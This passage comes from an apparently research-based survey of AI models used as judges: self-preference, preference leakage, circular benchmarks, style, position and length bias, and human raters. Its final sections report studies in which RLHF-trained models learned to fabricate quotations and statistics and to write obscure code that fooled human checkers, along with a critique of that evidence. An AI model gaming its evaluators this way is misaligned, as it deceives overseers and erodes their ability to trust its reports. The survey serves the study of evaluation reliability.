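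Nine models then judged the free-text answers as right or wrong without seeing the answer key. Their scores rose with the candidate's similarity to the judge, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this correlation is legitimate, since accurate candidates resemble accurate judges. But after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, every judge still showed a correlation between 0.35 and 0.65.

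One of their cases reproduces the worked example with real models. Qwen2.5-72B, as the judge, accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, and 67% of those from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version, scored with an answer key, the small Qwen model got 41% and the Llama model 51%. The small Qwen model was therefore ten points behind under the key but four points ahead under the judge. The two versions of a question aren't identical, so the differences between the judge's scores and the key's, 30 points for Qwen and 16 for Llama, are only rough estimates of how many wrong answers the judge accepted.

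The same research found that, among 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when different developers had built them. All the models date from early 2025 or before, and the evidence is correlational, because nobody knows how to make a model less similar to another without also changing how capable it is. If the trend has continued, a judge from a rival company is less independent than it appears, and methods that estimate accuracy from the agreement of several judges would be less reliable.

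### Judges that taught the candidate

Developers often train a model on text written by a stronger model because this costs less than hiring writers. If the stronger model later serves as the judge, it scores a model trained on its own text. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) call the resulting bias in that model's favor "preference leakage".

In the experiment, three teacher models (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B) each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained a separate copy of a small model, Mistral 7B, on each teacher's answers, then had the teachers judge contests between these students. For each student in a pair, they calculated the percentage by which its win rate under its own teacher exceeded its average win rate under both teachers. If GPT-4o's student wins 60% of contests when GPT-4o judges and 40% when Gemini judges, its average is 50% and the excess is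 10/50, or 20%. The pair's leakage score is the average of the two students' figures.

The score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini and 16.4% for Llama and Gemini. It was −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama, so leakage isn't inevitable. The pattern was the same with a second small model, Qwen 2.5 14B.

The effect weakened as the teacher and judge became less closely related. The team kept GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash as the teachers but replaced them as judges with two closely related models, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the score fell to 8.9%. With the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro as judges, it fell to 2.8%. Mixing in training text from other sources also reduced the effect, roughly in proportion, but there was no safe threshold below which it vanished.

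The judges don't seem to recognize the answers they favor. When asked to pick out their own students' answers, they did about as well as chance. The answers do differ in recognizable ways, since a small classifier trained to identify which of the three students had written an answer was right 82% of the time. Much of the leakage probably comes from style, because rewriting the answers to neutralize their style halved the leakage score for one pair of judges. Leakage was smallest on mathematical questions, which have definite answers.

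A leakage score shows that two judges disagree in a way that favors each judge's related models, but it can't show which judge is wrong. To find out, Li and colleagues compared GPT-4's judgments with human labels on pairs of answers in which one came from a model trained on GPT-4's outputs. GPT-4 was 17.8 percentage points more likely to wrongly pick that model's answer than to wrongly reject it. Adjusting GPT-4's scores with a separate set of examples reduced the difference to 7.3 points. This adjustment requires knowing which models were trained on which others' outputs, and most developers don't disclose their training data.

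### Systems that contain their own judge

A developer can also create the dependence without any training. For example, a chatbot might draft ten replies to each question and show the user the one scored highest by the earlier judge, which wrongly accepts that a four-hour gap makes drugs A and B safe. If nine replies warn against the combination and one recommends the gap, the user gets the bad advice. If the same judge later scores the chatbot, it passes that reply.

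Researchers in information retrieval, the study of search engines, have been arguing about this problem for several years. They test search systems with relevance judgments, which record whether a document helps with a given query. Human assessors used to supply these, but there are far too many documents for people to read, and AI models can label them almost instantly. Microsoft uses OpenAI's models for this in its search engine, Bing. *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023) raised an early concern that a model that can judge relevance can also rank documents by relevance, so the same model could end up both producing the rankings and grading them.

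Defenders of AI assessors have good evidence. UMBRELA, a toolkit that prompts a language model to label documents, ranked systems much as human assessors did in a 2024 competition. The defenders concluded that its labels could replace fully manual ones for measuring how well whole systems perform. Ian Soboroff, of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, objected that using a model's labels as the correct answers "handicaps the evaluation by setting that LLM as a ceiling on performance". In the worked example, this ceiling keeps the perfect model's score at 70%.

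Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment*, used the defenders' evidence against them. They see no fundamental difference between an AI assessor and a program that reorders search results. If UMBRELA's labels closely match human ones, it is a very good way to rank documents, and people who build search engines should use it, but then it can no longer score those search engines. One team in the competition had deliberately submitted systems that used AI relevance labels as the final ranking step.

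*LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) tested this by using UMBRELA to reorder the results of the competition's systems and then to score them. The reordering improved the results according to human assessors, so the judge was useful as a component, but its scores for the reordered systems were unreliable. UMBRELA scored twelve of them above 0.95, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, while human labels put them between 0.68 and 0.72. UMBRELA and the human assessors disagreed about which of two reordered systems was better for 18% of pairs, more than double the rate for the original systems.

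So the defenders were right about the systems they tested, few of which contained the judge. I think the critics have the stronger argument about future systems, because every developer has a reason to build in a good judge. Developers can also do this unintentionally, through shared training data or prompts. Dietz and colleagues suggest reserving one family of models for evaluation and keeping it out of every system being tested, although they concede that overlapping training data may still leave some bias. Their stronger proposal is to have several models vote, excluding any that are related to the system being scored.

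### Do reference errors affect all models equally?

Naser, Bani Awwad and colleagues (2026) built a whole benchmark out of AI outputs. *Engineering Reasoning and Instruction (ERI) Benchmark* has 57,750 questions from nine fields of engineering, and GPT-5 Mini wrote both the questions and the reference answers. Three AI judges, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral, scored seven models' answers from 1 to 5 by comparing them with the references. OpenAI's GPT-5 came first with 4.48, followed by Claude Sonnet 4 with 4.31 and DeepSeek V3.1 with 4.30.

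Naser and colleagues anticipate the charge of circularity. Their main defense is that mistakes in the reference answers "affect all models equally" and so can't distort the ranking, but they can if one model shares more of those mistakes than another. Suppose the references are wrong on 10 of 100 questions, the judges follow them, and two models are each right on 80 of the other 90. One model is from the same family as the model that wrote the references. On the ten bad questions, it repeats eight of the errors and gets two right, so it is right on 82 questions in total but scores 88. The other model is unrelated and gets all ten right, so it is right on 90 questions but scores 80.

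The defense is stronger if every model's errors are independent of the reference errors and no model's wrong answer matches a wrong reference answer. A model's score is then 0.9 times its true accuracy, so 90% becomes 81% and 50% becomes 45%. The errors still don't affect all models equally, because the stronger model loses nine points and the weaker one five, but the ranking stays the same. The claim about rankings therefore depends on independence, which a critic would doubt.

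OpenAI made the model that wrote the references, one of the three judges and the winning candidate, although Naser and colleagues also argue that the reference writer, the candidates and the judges "share no training pipeline". The ranking stayed the same whichever judge they used, which is evidence against favoritism by the OpenAI judge. It can't rule out a problem with the references, because all three judges used the same ones.

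Their remaining arguments rely on agreement among the three leading models. All three scored at least 4 on 68.8% of the questions, which the team takes as a sign that those references are sound. All three scored 3 or below on only 1.7%, which the team treats as an upper limit on the share of bad references. The team reasons that if GPT-5 Mini had written a false answer, strong models would have contradicted it and lost points. This holds for errors the strong models don't share, but an error they all share would produce high scores and count as evidence that the reference is good. The 1.7% therefore can't be an upper limit.

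GPT-5 may still have deserved to win. An easy test would be to have an Anthropic model write a second set of references for the same questions and see whether Claude ranks higher. Naser and colleagues plan to have experts check a sample against engineering codes and standards, which would be a better test.

### Models that approve the test items

Even when people write a benchmark's answer key, its makers may use an AI model to check the items and remove faulty ones. In *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, Tang and Qu (2026) studied this practice in grammar tests. Each item is a pair of sentences, one of which is supposed to be more acceptable, and a model gets credit if it assigns that one a higher probability.

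The test used 348 English sentence pairs, each already judged by about 20 people. On 19 pairs, no more than half of those people chose the sentence the benchmark's makers intended. A validator ought to flag these pairs, though they aren't necessarily faulty, since dialects differ. When three current models chose between the sentences, they caught between 9% and 20% of these pairs, while a single human judge caught 47%.

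Yet the same models agreed with the human majority on about 94% to 95% of all pairs, slightly more than a panel of five people did. They nearly always sided with the benchmark's makers, who were usually right. When asked to rate each sentence separately, the models caught more of the disputed pairs, between 38% and 52%, but also raised many more false alarms. These percentages are imprecise because there were only 19 disputed pairs, and the planned comparison with a panel of three people was inconclusive.

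Among pairs that people supported in English and Quebec French, ten small open models scored 18.9 percentage points lower on those that the main AI validator wrongly flagged than on those it accepted. A repeat in Dutch, with the whole procedure fixed in advance, found a gap of 13.4 points. In one French pair, 92% of the human judges preferred the word "copinages" to the English loanword "plugs", but six of the seven AI validation methods flagged the pair, and only two of the ten models got it right. Deleting every flagged pair raised the models' accuracy by 5.6 points more than deleting the same number at random, so the filter was removing questions that people could answer and the models couldn't.

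The circularity raised all ten models' scores by a similar amount, so their ranking hardly changed and something close to the ERI defense holds here. The scores were little worse for choosing between those models, but they overstated how well the models understand French.

### When a circle is harmless

How far circularity can distort scores depends on how often the judge is wrong. In the worked example, the judge's verdict is correct whenever its own answer is, so a candidate's score can't differ from its true accuracy by more than the judge's error rate. That judge was wrong 30% of the time, and it scored its copy 30 points too high and the unrelated model 24 points too low. If a judge is wrong only 1% of the time, no score is off by more than one point, and a candidate that leads another by more than two points must be more accurate. A copy of this judge would still score 100%, but its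 true accuracy would be 99%.

It is hard to find out how often the judge is wrong without already having the right answers. Physicists once had the same problem with temperature, as the philosopher Hasok Chang describes in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). To know whether mercury expands evenly as it warms, they had to compare its expansion with the true temperature. But they could measure temperature only with a thermometer, which relied on some substance expanding evenly.

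In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault found a way to test thermometers without a theory of what temperature is. He assumed only that an object has one temperature at a time, so if two thermometers of the same type give different readings in the same bath, at least one must be wrong. Regnault built mercury thermometers from different kinds of glass. They agreed at the freezing and boiling points of water but gave different readings at high temperatures. Air thermometers still agreed closely, even when he filled them with air of different densities. Although Regnault was using thermometers to test thermometers, a bad type could fail the test, as the mercury type did.

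Agreement among air thermometers was evidence that they were right because Regnault had varied the things he suspected of causing errors. It wasn't proof, since they might all have been wrong in the same way. The equivalent test for AI judges is currently much weaker. Running the same judge twice varies almost nothing. Switching to another company's model varies more, but Goel and colleagues' results suggest that many of the errors will stay the same.

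An AI judge can still be useful as an imperfect standard, as touch was before the thermometer, as long as the final judgment comes from another source. Using UMBRELA to reorder search results did no harm when people scored them. For test items, Tang and Qu similarly recommend having a model flag suspicious pairs and people review them before any are deleted, because many will be sound, and those are the ones models find hardest.

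## Do AI judges reward style over correctness?

An AI judge accepts a wrong answer when it shares the candidate's error. Even a judge that has the relevant fact can prefer a wrong answer because it is longer, tidier or more confident. Counting how often longer or more polished answers win doesn't show whether this happens, because those answers may also be better. Researchers get clearer evidence when they already know which answer is right, or when they plant an error and measure how much it lowers the score.

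### A false fact costs less than sarcasm

In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) altered answers to Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark in which an AI judge compares a model's answers with those of an older model. They started with the answers of the top-scoring model in their collection, a small fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama 3. In one copy, they changed an important fact in every answer, for example by turning a claim that a condition always holds into a claim that it never does. For the other copies, they told GPT-4o-mini to rewrite the answers without changing the factual claims. One rewrite made the answers as short as possible, and another gave them an obnoxious, sarcastic tone.

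Adding a false fact to every answer reduced the judged score by 13%, compressing the answers reduced it by 63%, and making them sarcastic reduced it by 96%. A model that started with a score of 40 would score about 35 with the false facts, 15 with compressed answers and less than 2 with sarcastic ones. Making the wording bland and repetitive reduced the score by 8%, not much less than the false facts did.

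These figures date from 2024, and the judge was also GPT-4o-mini, a small model of that year. The sarcastic rewrite changed whole answers, while the false fact changed only one claim in each. Users have good reason to mark down an obnoxious answer, and extreme compression can make an explanation useless even if every claim survives. The judge may have missed some false facts and noticed others but given them little weight, and the 13% figure doesn't separate these cases. Even so, a score that falls by only 13% when every answer contains an important error is a poor measure of correctness. Answers that don't respond to the question have also won high scores on judged benchmarks.

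### Judged scores and answer keys

If judged scores measured correctness, they should rank models much as answer keys do. Feuer and colleagues compared four benchmarks across eight leading models and found that the benchmarks based on preference agreed less with those based on ground truth than with each other. LiveBench and HELM, which use ground truth, had a correlation of 0.94. Arena-Hard-Auto and Chatbot Arena, which use preference, had a correlation of 0.81. Arena-Hard-Auto had a correlation of 0.51 with LiveBench and 0.40 with HELM. Chatbot Arena, which uses human votes, correlated somewhat more strongly with the two ground-truth benchmarks, at 0.65 and 0.68.

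With only eight models, a correlation of 0.51 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.3 to 0.9. A low correlation also isn't necessarily a fault, because a benchmark of helpfulness should sometimes rank models differently from a benchmark of knowledge.

Comparing the same model before and after training gives better evidence. The team assembled SOS-Bench ("Substance Outweighs Style"), which combines 19 existing benchmarks of world knowledge, instruction following and safety, all with ground-truth answers. They used it to study preference optimization, a stage of training in which a model learns from pairs of answers, one marked as better than the other. This stage raised one model's score on the judged benchmark Arena-Hard-Auto from 18.0 to 40.8, while its accuracy on world knowledge fell from 23.6% to 21.8%. Safety rose by five points, and instruction following rose by less than the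 margin of error. Two other models also gained on Arena-Hard-Auto and lost one or two points of world knowledge.

So a developer who watched only the judged score would have seen it more than double and missed that the model now got slightly more facts wrong. The answers may still have improved in ways that the 19 benchmarks don't measure.

### Does the verdict follow the rubric?

Benchmark makers often try to control what a judge rewards by listing criteria. In the 2024 experiments, the judge had to compare answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and give an overall verdict. Across the models, and averaged over four judges, the overall scores had a correlation of 0.999 with style scores, 0.96 with completeness, 0.88 with correctness, 0.73 with safety and 0.11 with conciseness.

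The 0.999 doesn't show that style determined the verdict, because a judge might decide which answer is better for good reasons and then also give that answer high marks for style. People do something similar when they rate a colleague they like as both clever and punctual, which psychologists call the halo effect.

A follow-up a year later, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, looked at individual comparisons and asked how well the five criterion scores predict the overall verdict. The team fitted a linear regression:

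oᵢ = β₀ + β₁fᵢ₁ + β₂fᵢ₂ + β₃fᵢ₃ + β₄fᵢ₄ + β₅fᵢ₅ + εᵢ.

Here oᵢ is the judge's overall verdict on comparison i, fᵢ₁ to fᵢ₅ are its scores on the five criteria, and εᵢ is whatever the criteria fail to predict. A program chooses the weights β that make the predictions as close as possible to the verdicts. The share of the variation in verdicts that the criteria explain is

R² = 1 − Σ(oᵢ − ôᵢ)² / Σ(oᵢ − ō)²,

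where ôᵢ is the predicted verdict and ō is the average one. If R² is 1, anyone who knew the five scores could work out the verdict exactly. If it is 0, the scores are no help. The team also tried a more flexible formula with squares and products of the criterion scores, and used whichever fitted better.

The unexplained share of the variance (1 − R²) was 26% for GPT-4o-mini and 45% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. For QwQ-32B, an open model, it was 52% when the model reasoned step by step before answering and about 60% when it didn't. For DeepSeek-R1-32B, it was 71% with reasoning and 87% to 91% without. Scores on the different criteria also rose and fell together, with rank correlations above 0.93 between most pairs. The judges apparently scored every criterion from one general impression, although the scores may also correlate because a strong model's answers are both more correct and more complete.

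Feuer and colleagues go beyond their evidence when they conclude that rankings from such benchmarks can be largely noise. All four judges were small models or are now old, and verdicts can be right even when much of their variation is unexplained. In their rubric, they told the judge to consider how much each criterion matters for the kind of question being asked. A judge that followed this instruction would give correctness more weight for a question about drug interactions and style more weight for a birthday poem. A regression with one set of weights for all questions counts that sensible adjustment as unexplained variation. The software also recorded "no preference" whenever it couldn't find a score in the judge's reply, which adds noise unrelated to the judge's opinion.

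Even a perfect fit wouldn't show that the verdicts are right, because all six numbers come from the same judge. The regression can only test whether the judge is consistent with itself.

The same limit applies to the final ranking. After the scores were converted to chess-style ratings, the criteria explained nearly 100% of the differences, which the team regards as an illusion of stability. Part of the improvement is legitimate, because averaging over 500 questions removes errors that vary between questions, but it can't remove a bias that affects every question, such as one toward bullet points. The follow-up does establish that a "correctness" score from a judge like these may be little more than a measure of its general impression.

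### JudgeBench and the judges of 2026

Testing whether a judge can recognize a correct answer requires questions with known answers. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) built *JudgeBench*, a set of 350 pairs of answers in which one is objectively correct and the other isn't. They drew on hard questions in general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding whose answers a program could check. GPT-4o answered each question several times, and they kept the questions it got right only some of the time. Because the same model wrote both answers in a pair, the answers are similar in style, and a judge's preference for its own writing can't affect its choice.

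The judge sees each pair of answers twice, with the order swapped the second time. It gets credit if it picks the correct answer both times, or picks it once and declares a tie the other time. A judge that always chooses the answer on the left scores zero, and one that picks at random each time scores 25%. GPT-4o scored 56.6% with the prompt from Arena-Hard-Auto. OpenAI's later reasoning model o3-mini scored 80.9%.

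In spring 2026, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on JudgeBench. They also measured position bias on MT-Bench, a set of comparisons with human verdicts. Position bias here is the distance between 50% and the share of wins that go to the answer in a given position, when every pair appears in both orders. A few of the results:

| Judge | Correct on JudgeBench | Position bias on MT-Bench |
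|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.4% | 3.8 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.6% | 0.4 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.0% | 1.5 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2% | 8.3 points |
| GPT-4o | 66.7% | 4.5 points |
| Qwen3 8B | 64.5% | 19.2 points |

Norman and colleagues counted a single judgment per pair instead of requiring two that agree, so their figures aren't comparable with Tan and colleagues'. GPT-4o scored ten points higher in their test. They also switched off step-by-step reasoning, which may have lowered some models' scores. Neither difference comes close to explaining a score of 96%. The best judges of early 2026 could tell right answers from wrong ones on these questions, and developers have released stronger models since.

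Small judges, which are popular because they are cheap to run, still lag behind larger ones. In October, *CLM-as-a-Judge* (Nandakishore, 2026) found that Qwen3-32B picked the correct answer in 61.5% of JudgeBench pairs with replies limited to 64 tokens (roughly 50 words). That limit leaves no room to work through a problem, so the model might do better with a higher one.

A judge that scores 96% may be right less often on new work. Tan and colleagues found that models judged answers about as accurately as they solved the questions themselves. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 64.6% of the questions and judged 64.3% of the pairs correctly. When the team rebuilt the pairs from Claude's own right and wrong answers, its accuracy as a judge fell to 44.8%. The questions in JudgeBench were hard for GPT-4o in 2024, but the best models of 2026 can probably solve most of them. Benchmark makers need judges most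 for tasks that the best models can't yet do reliably, and judges are likely to be less accurate on those tasks.

JudgeBench is also a weak test of whether judges reward style, because the two answers in each pair are so alike. A judge could score 96% on it and still prefer a better-formatted wrong answer to a plain correct one elsewhere.

### Fake citations, confident tone and tidy formatting

Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, took questions with known answers and had Llama 3.3 70B rewrite the wrong answer to look better than the right one. In one set of 500 pairs, the wrong answer had professional formatting, with equations and labeled steps, and the right answer was plain text. In another, the wrong answer was full of phrases such as "it is definitively established that" and the right answer was hesitant. In a third, the wrong answer cited invented studies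 and institutions. The table gives the share of pairs in which each judge chose the right answer. For the last column, the prompt warned the judge about the effect of citations.

| Judge | Formatting | Confident tone | Fake citations | Fake citations, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.6% | 99.0% | 78.8% | 90.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.2% | 92.4% | 71.2% | 82.8% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 91.2% | 92.8% | 51.0% | 74.8% |

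Formatting and tone hardly misled Claude Opus 4.6, but invented citations misled it in about one pair in five. The citation and confidence pairs both come from TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Claude was right on 99% of the confidence pairs, so it evidently had most of the facts and gave the citations too much weight. Gemma, a much smaller model from Google, did no better than chance.

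Yin and colleagues also had the judges review their own verdicts for bias and then decide again. This raised Claude's accuracy on fake citations to only 84.4%. In a typical failure, Claude identified the citation as invented and the claim as false, but still called its original verdict unbiased because the answer was relevant to the question.

The warning worked better, but the test can't show how much the judge improved. The answer with citations was wrong in every pair, so a judge that rejected any answer with citations would score 100%. In real use, many citations are genuine, so such a judge would penalize careful work. A fair test would need an equal number of pairs in which the well-sourced answer is correct.

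### Position and length

The order of two answers is unrelated to their quality, so any effect of order on a judge's score is an error. An effect of length is harder to interpret, because extra text may be padding or a warning the reader needs.

In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (July 2026), Yang, Hou and Yang studied how position bias and length bias change when a developer upgrades the judge. They tested four sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four successive releases from the Chinese company MiniMax. Their bias tests used LLMBar, a set of 419 answer pairs in which the worse answer often has superficial appeal. The smallest Qwen model changed its verdict in 32% of pairs when the answers swapped places, and the MiniMax models did so in 12% to 15%. To test for length bias, the team padded answers with a harmless stock passage. Their measure of the padding's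 influence was 0.547 for the smallest Qwen model and about 0.13 for the MiniMax models.

Stronger judges were less biased, but MiniMax's newest release still changed 14.7% of its verdicts. Across the eight judges, accuracy and the rate of changed verdicts had a correlation of −0.96. This correlation comes from one dataset and doesn't establish that greater ability reduces bias.

An upgrade didn't always make the judge more accurate, either. Among upgrades from one model to the next, only the one from the smallest Qwen model to the second smallest brought a statistically reliable gain, and only on two of the four datasets. On PandaLM, a broad set of everyday comparisons, the largest Qwen model was a point less accurate than the smallest. Replacing the judge can therefore change scores even when the answers stay the same, so a developer should have the new judge rescore old answers before ranking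 them with new ones on one leaderboard.

Judging every pair in both orders, as Arena-Hard-Auto does, keeps position bias from favoring either model.

Studies disagree on whether AI judges favor longer answers. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between the difference in length and the verdict, at most 0.01 for any of their 21 judges. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) paired answers with versions expanded to nearly three times their length. He scored each judge by the share of pairs in which it chose the longer answer minus the share in which it chose the shorter one. The scores were mixed, at +0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4. When the shorter answer was instead a full answer cut off partway, all five judges chose the complete version at least 88% of the time.

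The controlled pairs are more informative here than a correlation, because a correlation near zero can mean either that a judge ignores length or that it rewards padding in some answers and penalizes it in others. If length and quality are related, an accurate judge's scores should also correlate with length. Always choosing the longer answer was right in only 42% to 47% of pairs across the four sets of pairwise comparisons that Nandakishore used, so an accurate judge should lean slightly towards shorter answers on those pairs.

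### Is good style part of a good answer?

One reply is that a judge should reward style because readers care about it. If the warning against drugs A and B is in the middle of a dense paragraph, the woman with the heart medicine may miss it. An answer with the same facts but the warning in bold at the top is better for her.

This is a good reason to reward style when both answers are correct, but not to choose a well-formatted wrong answer over a plain correct one. Tan and colleagues propose that a judge first check whether an answer follows the instructions, then whether it is correct, and consider style only if the answers are equal on both. This order suits their pairs, where the wrong answer fails outright. For longer work it is too strict, since it would put an unreadable report above a clear one that gets a minor date wrong. A judge should deduct more for errors that do more harm. The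 2024 judge failed to do this, taking off 13% for an important false fact and 63% for brevity.

The reply also assumes that judges and readers prefer the same style. Soumik compared answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one in Markdown, which adds formatting such as headings and bullet points. Gemini 2.5 Pro favored the Markdown version by 0.76 on his scale from −1 to 1, Claude Sonnet 4 by 0.68 and GPT-4o by only 0.10. On 30 of these pairs, two people chose Markdown 57% of the time on average, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it 73% to 97% of the time. The sample is small and the judges date from 2024 and 2025, but the difference is large enough to suggest that these judges exaggerated a mild human preference.

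### Adjusting scores for length and style

A leaderboard can also try to remove the effect of style by statistics. Soumik mentions one such correction, the length-controlled win rate, which Dubois and colleagues introduced in 2024. The basic idea fits easily into the Bradley-Terry model that turns votes into ratings. The formula gets an extra term for length:

P(m beats n) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ξₘ − ξₙ + βd)).

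As before, ξₘ and ξₙ are the strengths of the two models. The new quantity d is how much longer m's answer is than n's, say in hundreds of words, and β is the effect of each extra hundred words on the judge's choice. A program estimates the strengths and β together from all the verdicts. The leaderboard reports how often m would beat n if their answers were the same length.

Suppose model X wins 70% of its comparisons with model Y, and its answers are always about 100 words longer. A win rate of 70% means odds of 7 to 3, whose natural logarithm is 0.85. If the program estimates β at 0.40 from other comparisons, the remaining 0.45 is the difference in strength. X would then win about 61% of comparisons if both models' answers were the same length. Further terms can adjust for the number of headings, bullet points or bold phrases in the same way.

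The program can estimate β only if the length difference varies enough between comparisons. If X wrote 100 words more than Y in every comparison, any split of the 0.85 between strength and length would fit the data equally well.

A harder problem is that β combines the judge's bias with any real value the extra words add, and the verdicts alone can't separate the two. Suppose a fair judge prefers longer answers to medical questions because they more often contain the necessary warning. The program would still find a positive β, and the adjustment would remove credit the longer answers had earned. When longer answers are typically worse, a fair judge produces a negative β, and the adjustment makes verbose models look better than they are.

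A style adjustment also corrects only for the features it measures. One based on counts of words and bullet points doesn't account for invented citations or an unjustified tone of certainty. If two answers have the same length and layout but one is wrong, the adjustment doesn't change the judge's verdict.

Editing answers gives a better estimate of the bias. If a researcher pads an answer without adding information and the judge scores it higher, the padding must be the reason. But the estimate may not apply to other texts. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) measures bias toward Markdown by putting a bullet point in front of a correct answer, and notes that the result depends on the answer's length. A correction based on one-line answers could therefore be wrong for a ten-page report.

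## Do human raters reward persuasiveness over correctness?

Researchers usually check AI judges against human verdicts, but people can also mistake a convincing answer for a correct one. A rater with a few minutes and no special knowledge has to rely on signs such as confidence, fluency and citations. These signs may be good enough for judging correctness as long as nobody optimizes for them, but a model trained to win approval might learn to produce them without becoming more accurate.

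### Training a model to win approval

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether human raters reward persuasiveness over correctness. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) is a common stage in training chatbots. Developers collect people's ratings of answers, train a reward model to predict those ratings, and then adjust the chatbot until its answers get higher predicted ratings. This training directly increases only the predicted ratings, so people may not approve of the new answers, and the answers may not be correct.

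The team measured all three on two tasks with known answers. QuALITY is a reading test with passages of about 5,000 tokens, which take roughly 15 minutes to read. The model had to choose between the right answer to a question and the most tempting wrong one, and write an argument for its choice. APPS is a set of programming problems with an average of 34 official tests each, and a solution counts as correct if it passes all of them.

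For the reading task, the team trained one model with a reward model that imitated human verdicts on similar arguments, and another with a reward model based on Chatbot Arena votes. They had too few human verdicts on programs to train a similar reward model for the programming task. In a pilot, people checked programs mostly by running a few simple tests, so the team rewarded any program that passed the two easiest official tests. This crude reward had a correlation of 0.59 with human verdicts, almost as high as the correlation between two people's verdicts (0.63). The correlation between actual correctness and human verdicts was only 0.49.

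The team then paid 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, to judge the reading answers, and ten computing students to judge the programs. The readers had three minutes per answer and could see the passage. The programmers had ten minutes and could run the code on their own tests. None of the judges knew whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF, and they earned more money for correct verdicts.

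| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong verdicts | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, human verdicts on arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three cases. In the first, the readers ended up doing worse than chance.

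Readers who had only become more lenient should have accepted more correct answers as well as more wrong ones. Let a be the change in correct answers accepted and b the change in wrong answers accepted, both as a share of all answers. If the number of correct answers stays the same, approval changes by a + b and the error rate by b − a. In the first case, a + b is 6.0 and b − a is 15.6, so a is −4.8 and b is 10.8. The readers accepted more wrong answers and fewer correct ones, so they had become worse at telling the two apart. In the other two cases, a is close to zero.

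The comments that people left with their verdicts help explain this. The reading model invented evidence both before and after training. Before training, the evidence was sometimes irrelevant, and the argument might start by defending one option and end by defending the other. After training, the model stuck to its choice and made up better quotations and statistics. The trained programming model wrote more tangled code with fewer helper functions, and its wrong programs often passed all the tests that the students thought of. One of these programs passed 26.8% of the official tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but its layout was clear enough for people to find the mistake.

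The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540), so they had not become careless. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead of a stand-in for approval, the false positive rate rose much less.

### A reward model that never saw the story

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll read this experiment's code for *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2025) and found that neither reward model for the reading task had access to the passage. Each scored an argument using only the question, the two options and the argument itself. An argument that a character is an alien would get the same score whether the story made the character an alien or a robot. The models could reward an argument for sounding plausible, but they had almost no information about whether it was true.

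The model in training was also missing most of the story, because the code cut each passage off after about 480 tokens. When Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened texts, it judged 86% to 88% of the questions unanswerable from the shortened version. That figure relies on GPT-4o's judgment, but GPT-4o answered at least 92% of the questions correctly when it had the full text. The trained models' answers also look like guesses. In a rerun of the original setup, each model favored one letter, A or B, and gave it about 98% of the time.

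A developer who wanted correct answers would try to avoid both problems. Chandna and colleagues corrected them in the version that used a general reward model, the kind based on Chatbot Arena votes. They gave both models the full story, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, which can take in longer texts, and had the model give its reasons before its answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original experiment.

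The team had made several changes at once, so they ran an ablation, a test that undoes one change to isolate its effect. They removed the story again and kept the other changes. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the story accounts for most of the gain. In their rerun of the original setup, reward had risen while accuracy fell. That pattern did not recur in the ablation, so it must have depended partly on the older model or some other detail, and not only on the missing story.

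The re-examination also has a large gap, since Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study. A model that is right 72% of the time still gives wrong answers, and nobody has measured how often people would accept them. They also reran only one of the three cases. In the programming task, the code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited solutions to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. Chandna and colleagues didn't fix these problems and retrain the model.

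Jiaxin Wen, the original study's first author, replied that leaving out the story was deliberate. Wen argued that judges in earlier research hadn't seen the story either, and that real raters don't have time to check a long article. Wen added that popular training software often cuts texts short. Chandna and colleagues answered that the original paper mentions neither feature, and that the judges in the earlier research had other evidence.

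The critics are right that the reading experiment is weak evidence about what RLHF does when developers set it up properly. But the human results support Wen's point about real raters. People who had the whole passage still accepted 65% to 70% of the trained models' wrong answers. They had three minutes for a text that takes fifteen minutes to read, so they were not much better able to check answers than a reward model without the story. A person or program that can't check an answer can judge only the argument for it, and training against such a judge improves the argument. When the reward model and the trained model both had the story, the same kind of training made the answers more accurate.

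### When persuasive models help the judge

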